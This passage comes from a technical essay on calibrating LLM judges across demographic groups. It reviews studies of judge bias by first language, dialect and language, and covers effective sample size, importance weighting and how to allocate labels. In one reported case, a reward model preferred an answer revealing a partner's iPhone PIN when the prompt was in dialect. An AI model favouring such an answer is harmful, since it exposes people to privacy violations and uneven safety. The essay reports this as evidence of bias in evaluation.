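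| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The correction clearly helps when the raters don't match the target population. But GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings for PRISM, and the main DICES results used persona ratings made by adding controlled errors to real human ratings. The target population in these tests also had roughly the demographics of the United States, and the experiments didn't estimate a separate standard for each group.

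When the target is a single group, that group's labels would again limit the method. If group B supplies a tenth of the ratings, its members get a weight of 10 (before any allowance for skipped ratings) and everyone else gets zero. Group A's ratings can improve the prediction m, but only group B's can correct its errors. If group B supplied no ratings, the overlap assumption would fail.

### Disagreement inside a group

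There is evidence that members of a group disagree with each other almost as much as with outsiders, which would make separate standards hard to justify. Across three datasets, Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how raters labeled the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also found generally small associations between raters' demographics and their labels for posts about US elections.

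These figures weaken the case for separate standards less than they appear to. With yes-or-no labels and two groups of equal size, same-group agreement on a text exceeds different-group agreement by (μ_A − μ_B)², where μ_A and μ_B are the shares of each group that answer yes. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other find a text offensive, members of the same group agree only 4 percentage points more often than members of different groups, and group membership explains only 4% of the variation. A 3.1-point difference in agreement is therefore compatible with groups that differ by about 18 points on a typical text. Most of the variation is between individuals, but a 20-point difference between group averages could still matter for a decision.

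However, group differences on single texts can cancel out over a whole collection, and a difference found in a small sample can disappear in a larger one. In the 1,000 offensiveness ratings that Mehrotra and colleagues used, men averaged 1.77 and women 1.58. Occhipinti and colleagues used more than 12,000 ratings from the same corpus and found almost no difference.

A group average can also misrepresent many of the group's members. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement within the communities was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The study had only 21 raters, recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so it can't show how common this is. Still, there was little agreement to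 support a single "Black standard" or "women's standard" for these posts. Some disagreement comes from inconsistent answers rather than different perspectives. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites research in which raters were inconsistent about a quarter of the time.

### Questions with a correct answer

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: a badly designed task, an ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. Separate standards make sense only for differences in perspective. If older and younger raters disagree because the instructions were unclear, the evaluator should rewrite the instructions.

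Some questions also have answers that don't depend on who is asked. If a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the dose is dangerous even if one group of users finds the answer acceptable. Letting that group set its own standard would mean approving a worse service for people less able to spot the mistake. Helpfulness is hard to judge partly because it combines accuracy, which has one standard, with qualities such as whether the tone is patronizing, which may have several. An evaluator could ask raters about accuracy and tone separately and use group standards only for tone.

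### Reaching one decision

A platform that has an average for each group still needs a rule for turning those averages into one decision. Suppose it removes any joke that at least half of people find offensive. For the joke that offends 20% of group A and 60% of group B, the average is 24% if the groups are weighted by size and 40% if they are weighted equally, so the joke stays up either way. If the platform instead removes anything that offends at least half of *any* group, the joke comes down. Better calibration doesn't settle which rule to use, and weighting by size brings back the majority's standard, which separate standards were meant to avoid.

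Sometimes a developer can avoid choosing a single standard by giving each group a different version of the product, such as a filter with adjustable settings. But a post that everyone sees needs a single rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes one proposal, jury learning, which selects a juror from each representative group. Someone still has to decide which groups get jurors and how many.

Affected people may want to take part in a decision as well as have their views estimated accurately. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes settings, direct judgment by the people concerned may matter more than statistical accuracy. Even if a model predicted group B's average perfectly, the group's members would still have no say in which rule the platform adopts.

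## How much judge error differs between groups

Whether a group needs its own calibration depends mainly on how much the judge's error rates differ between groups. In the example with invented error rates and 50 labels from group B, the shared curve gave the better estimate when the judge's sensitivity was 5 points lower in B than in A, and separate calibration did better when it was 15 points lower. Researchers have measured real error rates, but mostly on student essays and often with models that are now old.

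Some of these studies measure accuracy, meaning how often the judge agrees with the human label. Others measure signed bias, or how far the judge's average lies above or below the human one. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the outputs in each of two groups, but it makes all its mistakes in the first group by failing good outputs and all its mistakes in the second by passing bad ones. Its accuracy is 90% in both groups, but it understates the first group's pass rate by 10 points and overstates the second's by 10, which creates a false gap of 20 points. Accuracy can also differ between groups when bias does not. If a judge is wrong about 10% of one group's outputs and 30% of the other's, and each group's mistakes are split evenly between the two directions, both averages are right without correction, although the second group would need more labels to confirm it.

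### First language and essay marks

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements. The judge was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Gayed had fine-tuned on 480 human-marked essays. It marked 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, on a scale from 0 to 5. The writers had 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays from each. At least two trained raters had marked every essay, but the public data include only whether the score was low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

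The judge put 78% of the essays in the same band as the raters did. This figure hardly varied by language, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers, but within each band the judge's marks differed considerably between language groups. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. In this table, the offset is how far the judge's marks lie above or below the average for essays that the raters put in the same band, in standard deviations.

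| First language | Share of essays in the high band | Agreement, medium band | Agreement, high band | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | 64% | 86% | +0.55 |
| French | 42% | 76% | 79% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58% | 79% | 80% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 42% | 84% | 75% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | 87% | 74% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28% | 84% | 71% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | 89% | 69% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25% | 89% | 58% | −0.23 |
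| Arabic | 18% | 90% | 59% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | 92% | 52% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23% | 88% | 58% | −0.34 |

The judge gave speakers of the four European languages higher marks than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The difference was largest for medium-band essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band ones. A steady shift like this makes the judge more accurate for a group in one band and less accurate in another. In the low band, the judge agreed with the raters on 66% of essays by East Asian writers but only 48% of those by European writers, because it moved so many of the European essays up to medium. In the high band, it moved East Asian essays down.

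Comparing within bands matters because the raters' marks differed so much between languages. The judge tended to move marks towards the middle, lowering 27% of high-band essays and raising 42% of low-band essays. If it had done this at the same rate for every language, it would have put 49% of the German speakers' essays in the high band instead of the raters' 61%, and 19% of the Japanese speakers' instead of 17%. Comparing overall averages would then have shown a bias against German speakers, even though the judge's error rates within each band were the same for every language.

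Broad bands don't remove the problem completely. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and if German speakers' essays cluster near the top of it and Japanese speakers' near the bottom, a perfect judge would also give the German speakers higher marks. Gayed considers this possible but says the public data aren't enough to tell. The table supports this explanation, since the correlation across the 11 languages between the offset and the share of essays that raters placed in the high band is 0.94. Geography fits the data less well, because Hindi speakers have a high offset and Italian speakers don't.

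By a rough calculation, real differences in essay quality could explain about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band, and the rest would be bias. If human marks within each region follow a bell curve, the share of each region's essays in each band implies that European writers' essays are better than East Asian writers' by almost nothing within the low band, about 0.1 points within the medium band and 0.1 to 0.2 within the high band. Rater mistakes widen this difference, because an essay wrongly put in the low band is more likely to come from a group that usually writes well. If a fifth of the variation in marks is such noise, it adds roughly another 0.1 points in every band.

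The number of training essays from each group doesn't seem to be the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers (56 and 52) but had offsets in opposite directions, and Chinese speakers, who had written the most, still had a negative offset. The pattern isn't limited to Gemma either. Gayed describes an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) in which a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 marked 880 essays from the same collection. It was more lenient than the raters towards all four language groups tested, and most lenient towards German speakers.

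### Race, age and native speakers

Other studies of essay marking found smaller differences. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) used 2,466 texts from a Cambridge exam for learners of English, with the exam marks as the human standard. The researchers compared the signed errors of eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, between Asian and non-Asian writers, and between writers aged 25 or under and those over 25. The groups' errors were nearly identical on letters and argumentative essays. On commentaries and suggestions, some models' errors differed by up to 5%, which the researchers consider relatively mild.

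Gayed's regional gaps of 0.21 to 0.33 points are only 4% to 7% of the five-point scale, but they coincided with large differences in who reached the high band. The judge agreed with the raters on 86% of the German speakers' high-band essays and 52% of the Japanese speakers'. A small shift in marks can move many essays across a threshold if they lie close to it.

The categories are also broad. "Non-Asian" would combine German speakers (offset +0.55 in Gayed's data) with Italian speakers (−0.01). Oketch and colleagues control for the type of essay but not for the human mark, so if a judge pulls marks towards the middle, that pull could hide some favoritism towards the stronger group.

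*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's marking errors for native and non-native speakers. GPT-4o marked 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which trained raters had already marked from 1 to 6. In a separate session, it guessed from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker, and it was right about 82% of the time. Its average marking error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when the guess was right, and 0.04 points smaller when the guess was wrong or missing. These figures ignore the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether non-native writers' marks were too high or too low.

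The writers GPT-4o recognizes as non-native probably have the most noticeable problems with English, and their essays may just be harder to mark. Recognizing these writers may therefore not be why GPT-4o marks them worse. The groups also wrote about different topics. Of the 561 essays by non-native writers, 374 (67%) were about distance learning, compared with only 22% of the native speakers' essays. The overall comparison therefore mixes the effect of language with the effect of topic.

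Within the distance-learning essays, the gap for correctly identified writers was still 0.17 points, so the mix of topics can't fully explain it. The other five topics had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each, and errors were smaller for non-native writers on at least two of those topics. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller difference by gender. Average errors were about 0.06 points larger for girls than for boys, and most tests for gender bias were not significant.

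### The same text in two dialects

Comparing essays by different people always leaves some doubt about whether the essays were equally good. Studies of dialect can avoid this by giving a judge two versions of the same text.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*, using 1,843 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. For some prompts, human annotators had chosen the better answer, and for others, the better answer was the one from a stronger model. Software rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the dialect version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and reached 7 at most. It was statistically significant for 12 models.

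One of the prompts was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly preferred the answer that refused when the prompt was in Standard English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was in dialect ("What my partner iPhone PIN?").

Both answers in this test are in the same dialect, so a fixed penalty for dialect would cancel out. To measure such a penalty, Mire and colleagues compared each model's scores for the Standard English and dialect versions of the same answer. On the software translations, every model favored Standard English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written, most of them tweets and their translations, six models significantly favored Standard English, nine favored the dialect, and two showed no significant preference.

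Neither set of texts is ideal for measuring signed bias. The software translations can sound unnatural, and the models may be penalizing that instead of the dialect. The tweets came without a prompt, so they are unlike the text a reward model usually scores. Mire and colleagues have good evidence that these models were slightly less accurate on dialect, but it is much less certain whether the models also give dialect lower scores in ordinary use.

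*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses real tweets, a larger sample and newer models. Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard English, and six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labeled the sentiment of both versions. Gemma 3 gave both versions the same label 85% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 47% of the time. These figures measure consistency, because there were no human labels to show which version a model got wrong. Labeling sentiment is also a different task from judging quality.

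Some of these label changes have nothing to do with dialect. The researchers had Gemini translate the Standard English tweets back into African American English, which gave them two dialect versions of each tweet. Their figures imply that four of the six models gave the two dialect versions the same label roughly 92% to 97% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% when one version was in dialect and the other in Standard English. For these four, dialect seems to make a difference. Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek model gave the same label only about half the time in either comparison, so most of their inconsistency would remain if everyone wrote in the same dialect.

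The models also chose which of two continuations better followed a tweet in African American English, and most usually picked the one in Standard English. Gemma 3 picked the African American English one 63% of the time in one test and 43% in another, so its preference reversed between tests.

### The same answer in six languages

A chatbot company is more likely to worry about languages than dialects. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot response, such as whether it was safe, helpful or culturally sensitive. Three hundred responses were to requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 were to requests about violence,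 self-harm and crime. The researchers used Google Translate to translate all of them into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

When judging whether advice was safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in two languages 80% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. In one example, Gemini called an answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe even though it lacked the warning too.

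High agreement between languages doesn't always mean that a judge is accurate. The judge Command A gave the same verdict across languages 99% of the time, but after correction for chance its agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A judge that calls almost everything safe will be consistent across languages even if it can't tell safe answers from unsafe ones. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on every piece of advice in every language. If some of that advice was unsafe, the judge has identical error rates in all six languages, but its Youden's J is zero in each, which means its verdicts are useless for telling safe advice from unsafe advice.

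Rewording an answer in English had about as much effect as translating it. Across paraphrases of the same advice, Haiku's safety verdicts matched 85% of the time and Gemini's 78%. Some paraphrases were deliberately more enthusiastic or more cautious, so a different verdict could be justified. The choice of judge made a bigger difference. Unlike the other judges, Haiku rated most of the advice unsafe. Agreement between judges was close to chance in English, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu.

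Judges agreed with each other much better about the violence-related responses. Their chance-corrected agreement on safety was 0.60 in English but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, which might mean they are less reliable in those two languages. But raw agreement was about 90% in all three languages and there were 56 responses per language, so the difference comes from a small number of verdicts.

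Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that verdicts can change with language. But they had no human labels, so a company couldn't use their results to work out whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient on its Bengali answers, or by how much.

### When a test finds no difference

Some of the evidence for shared calibration comes from tests that found no differences between groups. In an appendix, Mehrotra and colleagues used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to label irony, sarcasm and hate speech in three datasets. They drew 1,000 labels by individual raters from each dataset and compared how often the model disagreed with raters of different genders, ages, ethnicities and nationalities. The disagreement rates ranged from 15% to 39%.

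Running many tests produces some "significant" results by chance, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. They counted 21 tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0024. (Their table lists 24, but the outcome is the same either way.) No result passed, and the smallest p-value was 0.031.

But the sarcasm data contain a difference that would matter if it were real. With a few examples in the prompt, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time, with White raters 28% of the time, and with other ethnic groups between 23% and 30% of the time. The sample had 117 ratings from Black raters and 746 from White raters, so by the usual formula, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference between those two groups runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. This comparison may stand out only because it is the most striking of many, so the interval doesn't prove there is a difference,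 but it isn't evidence of equality either.

A p-value above the threshold means only that chance could have produced a difference as large as the one observed. When a group is small, chance can produce large differences, so a real difference is easy to miss. If the judge's true error rate were 10 points higher for Black raters than for White raters, a direct comparison with these sample sizes would be significant at the corrected threshold only about one time in six. The true difference would have to be about 19 points for the comparison to be significant four times out of five.

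Some tests can't reach significance on a very small sample, however large the difference. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, fine-tuned BERT, a much older and smaller language model, to mark short science answers by eighth-grade students in California from 0 to 2. To see whether the model changed the gap in average marks between English learners and other students, they compared its gaps with the human markers' gaps on five of the questions. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs of the five differences and their ranks by size. Even if the model had widened the gap on all five questions, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant at the 0.05 level.

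The size of a difference is more informative than a significance test if there is enough data to measure it well. Six other questions each had about 30,000 answers from English learners. The median gap on these questions was 0.539 points in the human markers' scores and 0.543 in the scores from a model trained on the natural mix of students, which suggests that the model left the gap almost unchanged.

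The mix of training data mattered on the ten questions that had only about 200 answers from English learners. The median gap was 0.49 points for the human markers, 0.47 for a model trained on the natural mix, 0.37 for one trained on equal numbers from both groups, and 0.14 for one trained only on English learners. The last model gave the right mark only 54% of the time, so its small gap does not make it the fairest. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave everyone the same mark.

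### Equal error rates with unequal bias

Mehrotra and colleagues' tests have another limitation, which more data wouldn't fix. They compare only how often the judge disagrees with raters, not in which direction. This matters in the hate-speech data, where three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three other people labeled each tweet. One group called 5% of the sampled tweets hateful and the other called 21% hateful, yet the judge disagreed with the two groups about equally often (15% and 17% of the time when the prompt included examples).

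With this prompt the judge gives each tweet a single verdict, as with the joke that offended one group more than the other. Its signed bias must therefore differ between the two groups by about 16 points, just as their own labels do. A shared correction would leave that difference in place, even though the test of error rates found nothing. (With only six raters in total, we can't generalize from this to Muslim immigrants or anyone else.)

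The main experiments in the same paper measured errors in group averages, which is closer to what calibration needs. GPT-5.2's error for raters aged 50 and over was large on politeness as well as offensiveness. With a few examples in the prompt, its politeness error was 16.3 points for the oldest group, 3.8 for the middle group and 2.5 for the youngest. The oldest group's figure is uncertain because only about 46 of the 1,000 politeness ratings came from that group.

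### Which differences are large enough to matter

The case for separate calibration is clearest for subjective ratings by people of different ages. For offensiveness, GPT-5.2's error was about 10 to 17 points larger for the oldest raters than for either younger group, depending on the group and the prompt. That is comparable to the false 12-point gap in the running example. Many models' ratings are also closer by default to those of White, college-educated raters, which supports separate calibration too, though those differences are smaller.

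A writer's first language matters when a decision depends on whether an essay's mark passes a threshold. The judge's agreement with high human marks was 34 percentage points lower for Japanese speakers than for German speakers. Even if half of this gap reflects real differences in quality, the remaining 17 points are slightly more than the 15-point difference in sensitivity that favored separate calibration. The case for separate calibration is weaker for an average mark, where the whole regional gap was at most a third of a point on the marking scale.

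Gender made little difference to essay marks, and English-learner status made almost no difference to marks for short science answers when the scorer had plenty of training data. A shared correction would probably work well in both cases. For dialect, the measured loss of accuracy is small and the signed bias is unclear. The evidence on languages lacks the human labels needed to measure how much judge error differs between them, although errors might well be largest in the languages the judge handles worst.

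None of these eight studies used the leading models of late 2026. Most used models from 2025 or earlier, and Guo and colleagues' BERT dates from 2018. Only Mehrotra and colleagues tested models close to the frontier of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that a more capable model was not always a better judge. On offensiveness, with examples in the prompt, the error averaged over demographic groups was 13.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.3 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator who switches to a newer judge would therefore have to measure its errors for each group again.

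## How much data each group has after weighting

An evaluator needs human labels to measure a judge's errors in a group, but the number of labels can overstate how much information they provide. Group B in the running example has 50 labels. If the evaluator has to weight some of them much more heavily than others, they may provide only as much information as about 17 equally weighted labels.

Evaluators use weights when the labeled sample doesn't match the population they care about. Suppose 10% of group B's labels are for answers to spoken questions, but a new phone app has since raised the share of spoken questions to about half. Counting each of those labels ten times as much as the others corrects the mix. Weights also let a company use its old chatbot's logged answers to estimate how well a new chatbot would do, by giving more weight to the answers the new one would be likely to write.

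### Effective sample size

The usual measure of what remains after weighting is

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the ESS equals the number of labels, and it falls as the weights become more unequal. If the weights average one, the ESS divided by the number of labels is 1 / (1 + variance of the weights).

In the phone-app case, 45 of group B's labels have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 10. All of group A's labels have a weight of 1.

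| | Labels | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights | ESS | ESS as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Group B | 50 | 95 | 545 | 17 | 33% |
| Overall | 500 | 545 | 995 | 299 | 60% |

Five labels carry more than half of group B's weight, even though the overall figure looks adequate. If a rater changed one of those five verdicts, B's estimated pass rate would move by 10.5 points. Weighting raises the standard error of B's average human label from 5.7 points to 9.8, assuming the weights are unrelated to whether the answers are good.

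A percentage threshold can miss this problem in a small group, where the number of outputs left after weighting matters more than the percentage. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a default minimum of 30%, which keeps the variance from growing by more than a factor of 3.3, and group B passes with 33%. They chose their defaults for evaluations with about 5,000 outputs, where 30% still leaves 1,500.

A low overall ESS can also be harmless. Suppose the evaluator labels 250 outputs in each group. To estimate the overall pass rate, the evaluator must weight each label in A nine times as heavily as each label in B, which gives an overall ESS of 305. That is almost the same as the overall ESS in the table, but each group here has an ESS of 250 because the weights within each group are equal.

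### Why weights need rescaling within a group

Software often rescales weights so that they average one over the whole sample. In the phone-app case, it divides them all by 1.09, so group A's weights average 0.92 and group B's average 1.74. An evaluator who multiplied each of B's labels by its weight and divided the total by 50 would estimate a true pass rate of 80% as about 139%.

Dividing by the sum of B's own weights fixes this. It doesn't increase B's ESS, because the formula gives the same result when every weight in a group is multiplied by the same number. It also removes the information about the group's share of the population. The original weights imply that B makes up 17% of the target population (95 of 545), but B counts for 10% again after rescaling within each group. The evaluator therefore has to record the true shares separately and use them when combining the groups.

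### Reusing an old system's answers

For a logged answer, the weight is

W = probability that the new system gives this answer / probability that the old system gives it

Landesberg and Narayan computed these probabilities by running each logged answer through both models and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Small differences per token can therefore produce very large weights. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the old one does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. In their data, the weights for one new system spanned 130 orders of magnitude.

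They stabilized the weights in three steps:

1. Sort the logged answers by judge score and fit an isotonic curve to the weights. Do this twice, once with a curve that never falls and once with a curve that never rises, and rescale each set of fitted weights to average one.
2. Mix the rising weights, the falling weights and a constant weight of 1, in whatever proportions give the final estimate the least variance.
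3. As an optional last step, if the variance of the weights is still above a cap, move all the weights towards one until it isn't.

The fitted weight for each answer comes from curves fitted without that answer.

The first step can greatly raise the ESS without adding any information. Suppose five answers, in order of judge score, have weights of 0.1, 4.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an ESS of 1.2. The rising curve merges the last four and gives each a weight of 1.225. This raises the ESS to 4.2, although the log still contains only one answer that the new system would be likely to give. The third step caps the variance, by default at one, which keeps the ESS at 50% or more, so it always passes the 30% threshold.

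In their Chatbot Arena test, Llama 3.3 70B with the standard prompt was the old system and the other four versions were the new ones. Stabilization raised the ESS from under 1% to between 82% and 95% for three of the four new systems. But the resulting estimates ordered only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and identified the best of the five systems 19% of the time, when chance would give 20%. Calibrated judge scores on fresh answers ordered 92% to 94% of pairs correctly.

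The high ESS may help explain the poor rankings. When all the weights are close to one, every new system's estimate is close to the plain average of the old system's scores. At an ESS of 95%, the weighted average can differ from the plain one by at most about 0.23 standard deviations of the scores. This would also explain why the estimates, excluding the one for the deliberately bad system, were off by only 2.5 points on average. The other systems were similar in quality, so the old system's average was a decent guess for each but didn't help rank them.

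### Whether the log contains relevant answers

A high ESS means that no handful of answers dominates the estimate. It doesn't mean that the log contains the kind of answers the new system would give. Landesberg and Narayan prove a lower limit on the error that depends on this. Take a set of answers that are typical of the new system. Then

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β × n) × √(1 + χ²)

Here n is the number of logged answers, and α and β are the shares of the new and old systems' answers, respectively, that fall in the typical set. σ is the smallest spread in the outcome for any prompt and answer in the set, and χ² measures how differently the two systems distribute their answers within it.

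The proof counts only the variance from noisy outcomes within the typical set. If β is small, a few logged answers must represent most of what the new system would write, so they need large weights, which magnify the noise in their outcomes. The ESS inside the typical set is β × n / (1 + χ²), which limits precision. The proof uses the exact weights, so a stabilized estimate can have a smaller standard error than the limit, but only by introducing bias.

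They propose a check called target-typicality coverage, which estimates β. The evaluator measures how improbable each answer is under the new model, averaged over the answer's tokens, and sets a threshold that 90% of the new system's own answers meet. Coverage is the share of logged answers that also meet this threshold. They advise against relying on the log if coverage is below 70%.

| New system | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilized | Coverage | Multiplier from the limit |
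|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Same model, modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Deliberately bad | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Only the copy of the old system passes. It uses the same model and prompt as the old system, so its weights should be exactly one, its ESS 100% and its coverage about 90%. It falls short on all three because the computed probabilities are unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failed rankings to both the unreliable probabilities and the poor coverage, and say they can't cleanly separate the two.

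Judging by the multipliers, coverage seems to be the smaller part of the limit. For the three systems that fail the check, α / √β is only 1.3 to 2.1. If the multiplier is the product of the two terms in the formula, most of it comes from χ², which the coverage check doesn't measure. The modified prompt has the best coverage of the three but also the largest multiplier. So while low coverage is a good reason to distrust a log, high coverage is weak evidence that the log is adequate.

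Longer answers reduce coverage even when the probabilities are exact. In a simulation with exact weights, coverage fell from over 80% for 25-token answers to under 1% for 400-token answers when the two systems differed moderately or greatly. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating fresh answers with the new system whenever possible, though an evaluator may still need weights to match the population of users.

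### A healthy ESS in a group with no relevant data

Landesberg and Narayan's method implies that a small group can have a high ESS but almost no relevant data, though they didn't test any of this on groups of people. A stabilized weight depends only on the answer's judge score, so if 90% of the log comes from group A, the weights for group B's answers come mostly from group A's answers with similar scores.

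Suppose the old chatbot almost always answered Bengali questions in English and the new one answers them in Bengali. Of 1,000 logged answers to Bengali speakers, perhaps 20 are in Bengali. The raw weights would reveal how little relevant data there is, because those 20 answers would have nearly all the weight. The stabilized weights could be close to one for all 1,000 answers, so the group's ESS would be close to 1,000 even though the estimate would mostly describe the old chatbot's English answers.

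The coverage check can also miss this if the evaluator runs it on the whole log. If Bengali speakers supply a tenth of the log and have 2% coverage, while everyone else has 80%, the overall coverage is 72%, which passes. To report a figure for a group, an evaluator has to compute the coverage within that group.

Stabilization can also give a group the wrong total weight. In theory, the exact weights average one for every prompt, and so for every group of users. The stabilized weights average one only over the whole log. Suppose they are 1.2 for answers that the judge passes and 0.4 for those it fails. The judge passes 76% of answers in group A and 64% in group B, so the weights average 1.01 in A and 0.91 in B. Without rescaling within groups, B's estimate would be about 9% too low for this reason alone.

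### How much a judge adds to each label

Even without weights, 50 labels in one group can be worth more than 50 in another, because the judge may be more informative about one of the groups. With plentiful judge scores and the best λ, PPI++ multiplies the variance of an average of human labels by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. Each label is then worth 1 / (1 − r²) labels. For a judge that passes or fails each output, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the squared correlation as

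r² = θ / (1 − θ) × (Se − p)² / (p × (1 − p))

In the running example, θ is 0.8 in both groups. In group A, the formula gives 4 × (0.90 − 0.76)² / (0.76 × 0.24) = 0.43, so each label is worth 1.75 labels. In group B, it gives 4 × (0.75 − 0.64)² / (0.64 × 0.36) = 0.21, so each label is worth 1.27. Group A's 450 labels are then equivalent to about 789, and group B's 50 to about 63. Using the judge therefore raises the ratio of A's data to B's from 9:1 to about 12:1. In the phone-app case, B's labels would be worth about 17 × 1.27 = 21, provided the weights are also unrelated to the judge's errors.

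How often a judge agrees with human raters is a poor guide to how much information its scores add. Suppose 90% of a group's outputs are good, and the judge passes 90% of outputs at random. It agrees with the raters 82% of the time and gets the average right, but its scores have zero correlation with the human labels. An evaluator would learn nothing from those scores without already knowing that their average was right.

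Dorner and colleagues also prove that the judge can't save more than half of the human labels if it agrees with them at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system gets its outputs right. Under those conditions r² is at most 0.5, so each human label is worth at most two labels used without the judge.

For example, suppose a chatbot and its judge are each right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. At best, it marks every bad output as "fail" along with an equal number of good ones, so only half of its "fail" verdicts are correct. In that case r² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge.

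The theorem applies to group B, where the judge is right 76% of the time and the chatbot 80%, but not to group A, where the judge is right 88% of the time. For judges that make fewer mistakes than the system they judge, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to 2/ε, where ε is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the system's. In group A, ε is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so the limit is 3.3, well above the actual figure of 1.75.

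In their experiments with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, a pass-or-fail judge more than doubled the value of a label only when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of fixed answers, it also slightly more than doubled the value of a label for Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, and a company that uses one of the strongest current models to judge a small, cheap chatbot might need less than half as many labels. The savings could still differ between groups. If that judge is much better than the chatbot at English but no better at Bengali, the factor-of-two limit would apply only to Bengali speakers.

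The theorem covers unbiased estimates from randomly sampled pass-or-fail labels, and methods that use only an output's score and label. It does not cover partial pooling, because partial pooling accepts some bias. Stratified PPI is a partial exception, but in the paper's tests on strong models it rarely more than doubled the value of labels compared with ordinary stratified sampling.

### Dividing a fixed number of labels

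Before collecting labels, an evaluator can decide how many each group gets. Proportional allocation follows the groups' shares of the outputs, and equal allocation gives every group the same number. Stratified PPI uses error-based allocation, also called Neyman allocation. To estimate an overall average, it gives each group a number of labels proportional to the group's share multiplied by its standard deviation. To estimate the gap between two groups, it makes the number proportional to the standard deviation alone. *Position* (2025) uses the same formula to divide runs of a model among equally important questions.

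This table shows the standard errors for the running example with 500 labels and a separate PPI++ estimate in each group, in percentage points.

| Allocation | Labels in A | Labels in B | Group A | Group B | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 450 | 50 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Error-based, for the overall average | 442 | 58 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| At least 150 per group | 350 | 150 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
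| Equal | 250 | 250 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Error-based, for the gap | 230 | 270 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The choice of goal matters far more than adjusting the allocation for each group's error. Error-based allocation hardly improves on proportional allocation for the overall average, or on equal allocation for the gap. But moving 100 labels from A to B cuts B's standard error by about 40% and raises the overall standard error by only a tenth of a point. A minimum number of labels for each group looks like the best compromise here for an evaluator who wants both the overall figure and a usable figure for group B.

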